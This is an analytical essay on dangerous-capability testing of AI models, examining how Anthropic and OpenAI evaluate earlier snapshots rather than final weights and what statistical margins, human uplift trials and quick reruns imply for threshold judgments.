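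For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the highest score on each automated biology test as an estimate of the upper limit of the model's capabilities. On the influenza task that score was 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, so one lucky run could have put it over the threshold. Overstating capabilities is a conservative error, but it may lead the developer to restrict a model that does not need restricting.

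A lucky high score stops being conservative when the developer uses it as the baseline for judging the next model. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to be below its threshold for automated research partly because a stronger model was already below it. If luck raised the older model's score by 6 points, a new model could be several points more capable and still appear weaker. A developer making such comparisons needs its best estimate of the older model's ability, not that model's highest score.

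### Reusing human trials

Trials with human participants are among the slowest tests to repeat. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave people 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of the model without safeguards. The model raised the average grade from 24% to 50% among outside participants, and from 27% to 57% among Anthropic employees. In both cases, the grade with the model was about 2.1 times the grade without it, and Anthropic considered up to 2.8 times acceptable. To reach that limit, the released model would have needed to raise the assisted groups' average grades by another 17 to 19 points.

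Anthropic did not repeat the trials on the final model. Instead, it checked that the final model's scores on all the automated tests fell within the range of the earlier snapshot's scores.

A check like this has a good chance of catching a broad improvement. Suppose each automated score has a standard error of 5 points and the developer accepts any result within 10 points of the snapshot's true score. A final model that had gained 8 points on every test would pass a single test about two times in three, but would pass six independent tests only about 8% of the time. A gain in one skill would be much easier to miss, because it might affect only one or two tests.

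The check also misses any improvement that automated tests don't measure. Someone who works with a model for two days benefits if it points out their mistakes and keeps a long plan consistent. Late training could make the model better at both without raising its score on multiple-choice questions. Tests on which the snapshot already scores close to the maximum can't show much improvement either.

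Anthropic had less assurance for Sonnet 4, because it thought the earlier snapshot in the trial was "likely less capable" than the released model. People without the snapshot averaged 25% and people with it averaged 42%, which Anthropic reports as 1.70 times the unassisted score. The assisted group would have had to average 70%, or 28 points more, to reach the limit of 2.8 times. The group using Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times, and Anthropic decided that this was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

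Sonnet 4's margin is smaller after accounting for the size of the trial. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic gives the averages as 25% ± 13% and 42% ± 11%. If the ± values are standard deviations and each group had eight people, the true ratio could be as high as about 2.4, which would leave room for about 7 points of growth and missed capability combined. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the ratio could already be close to 2.8, which would leave almost no room.

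Besides the trial, Anthropic relied on experts from Deloitte, who questioned both models and found Sonnet 4 similar to 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The company planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

The table shows how Anthropic has justified using earlier snapshots in human trials.

| Model | Anthropic's comparison with the released model |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Final automated scores within the earlier snapshot's range |
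| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Snapshot "likely less capable" |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Automated scores indicated comparable capabilities |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | No direct comparison; capabilities expected to be similar |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Snapshot "representative" |

A direct comparison would have been most useful for Mythos 5, which Anthropic found harder to place below the CB-2 threshold than any earlier model.

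### Rerunning a short set of tests

A developer that cannot repeat its slow tests can still run some quick ones on the final weights and compare the scores with the snapshot's. It can then estimate the growth allowance instead of guessing it. Suppose the final model scores 2 points higher than the snapshot on 100 questions, with a standard error of 5 points. The true growth could be as high as 10.2 points. For the same difference on 400 questions, with a standard error of 2.5 points, the upper limit would be 6.1. The first test in the worked example tolerates 6.8 points of growth, so only the 400-question rerun would be precise enough to show that growth is within that limit.

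This works only if improvement on the quick tests predicts improvement on the slow ones. A useful set would include long tasks and others that the snapshot passes only some of the time.

Testers also need to correct the final model's score for refusals, or choose related questions that it will answer.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes a similar approach, in which only the red teaming and two persuasion tests used a near-final snapshot. For o1, OpenAI mentions a final round of tests before launch but published dangerous-capability scores only for a near-final snapshot, so readers cannot tell whether the scores changed in the final round.

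The developer should decide before the rerun how large an increase would make it repeat the slow tests. Otherwise it will have to decide just before launch, when a delay is most disruptive.

### The case for near-final tests, and the reply

If every test had to use the final weights, a developer would have to delay a finished model's release for weeks or shorten the tests. Testing earlier snapshots gives the developer time to build safeguards and fix tests that do not work. The last changes to a model may also be minor, as OpenAI judged they were for o1.

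When a snapshot falls far short of the threshold for concern, it can matter little exactly which snapshot was tested. In one trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures. Biologists who used an earlier helpful-only snapshot averaged 4.3 failures, while those who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. To reach that threshold, the released model would have had to eliminate another 2.5 failures, slightly more than the difference between the snapshot and Opus 4.6. The last part of training is unlikely to have achieved that.

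METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* applies the same reasoning to whole models. Under the framework, low-cost tests are suitable while a developer's models are substantially behind the most capable ones, but more thorough tests are required once those models catch up. Similarly, Anthropic may skip human trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

These arguments are sound for weak models but become less convincing as the margin narrows. A change that looks minor to the developer can have a large effect if it fixes the fault that was limiting the model, as better instruction-following may have done for o1's hacking ability.

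A very low score can also make the margin look wider than it is. The earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, while the newer snapshot succeeded in three of ten. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every attempt fails, so the allowance for chance would also be zero. But a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

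The elicitation shortfall is a problem even when nothing changes after the test. Mowshowitz thought o1's scores were too low to trust even as a measure of the weaker snapshot. OpenAI wrote that its results "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks" because more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal more. A short human trial might also miss effects on people who use a model for weeks or months.

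OpenAI rated o1 as low risk in cybersecurity without publishing a figure for how much capability its tests might have missed. Testing the final weights would have removed the need to allow for capability gains after the snapshot, but ruling out dangerous capabilities would still have required that figure.
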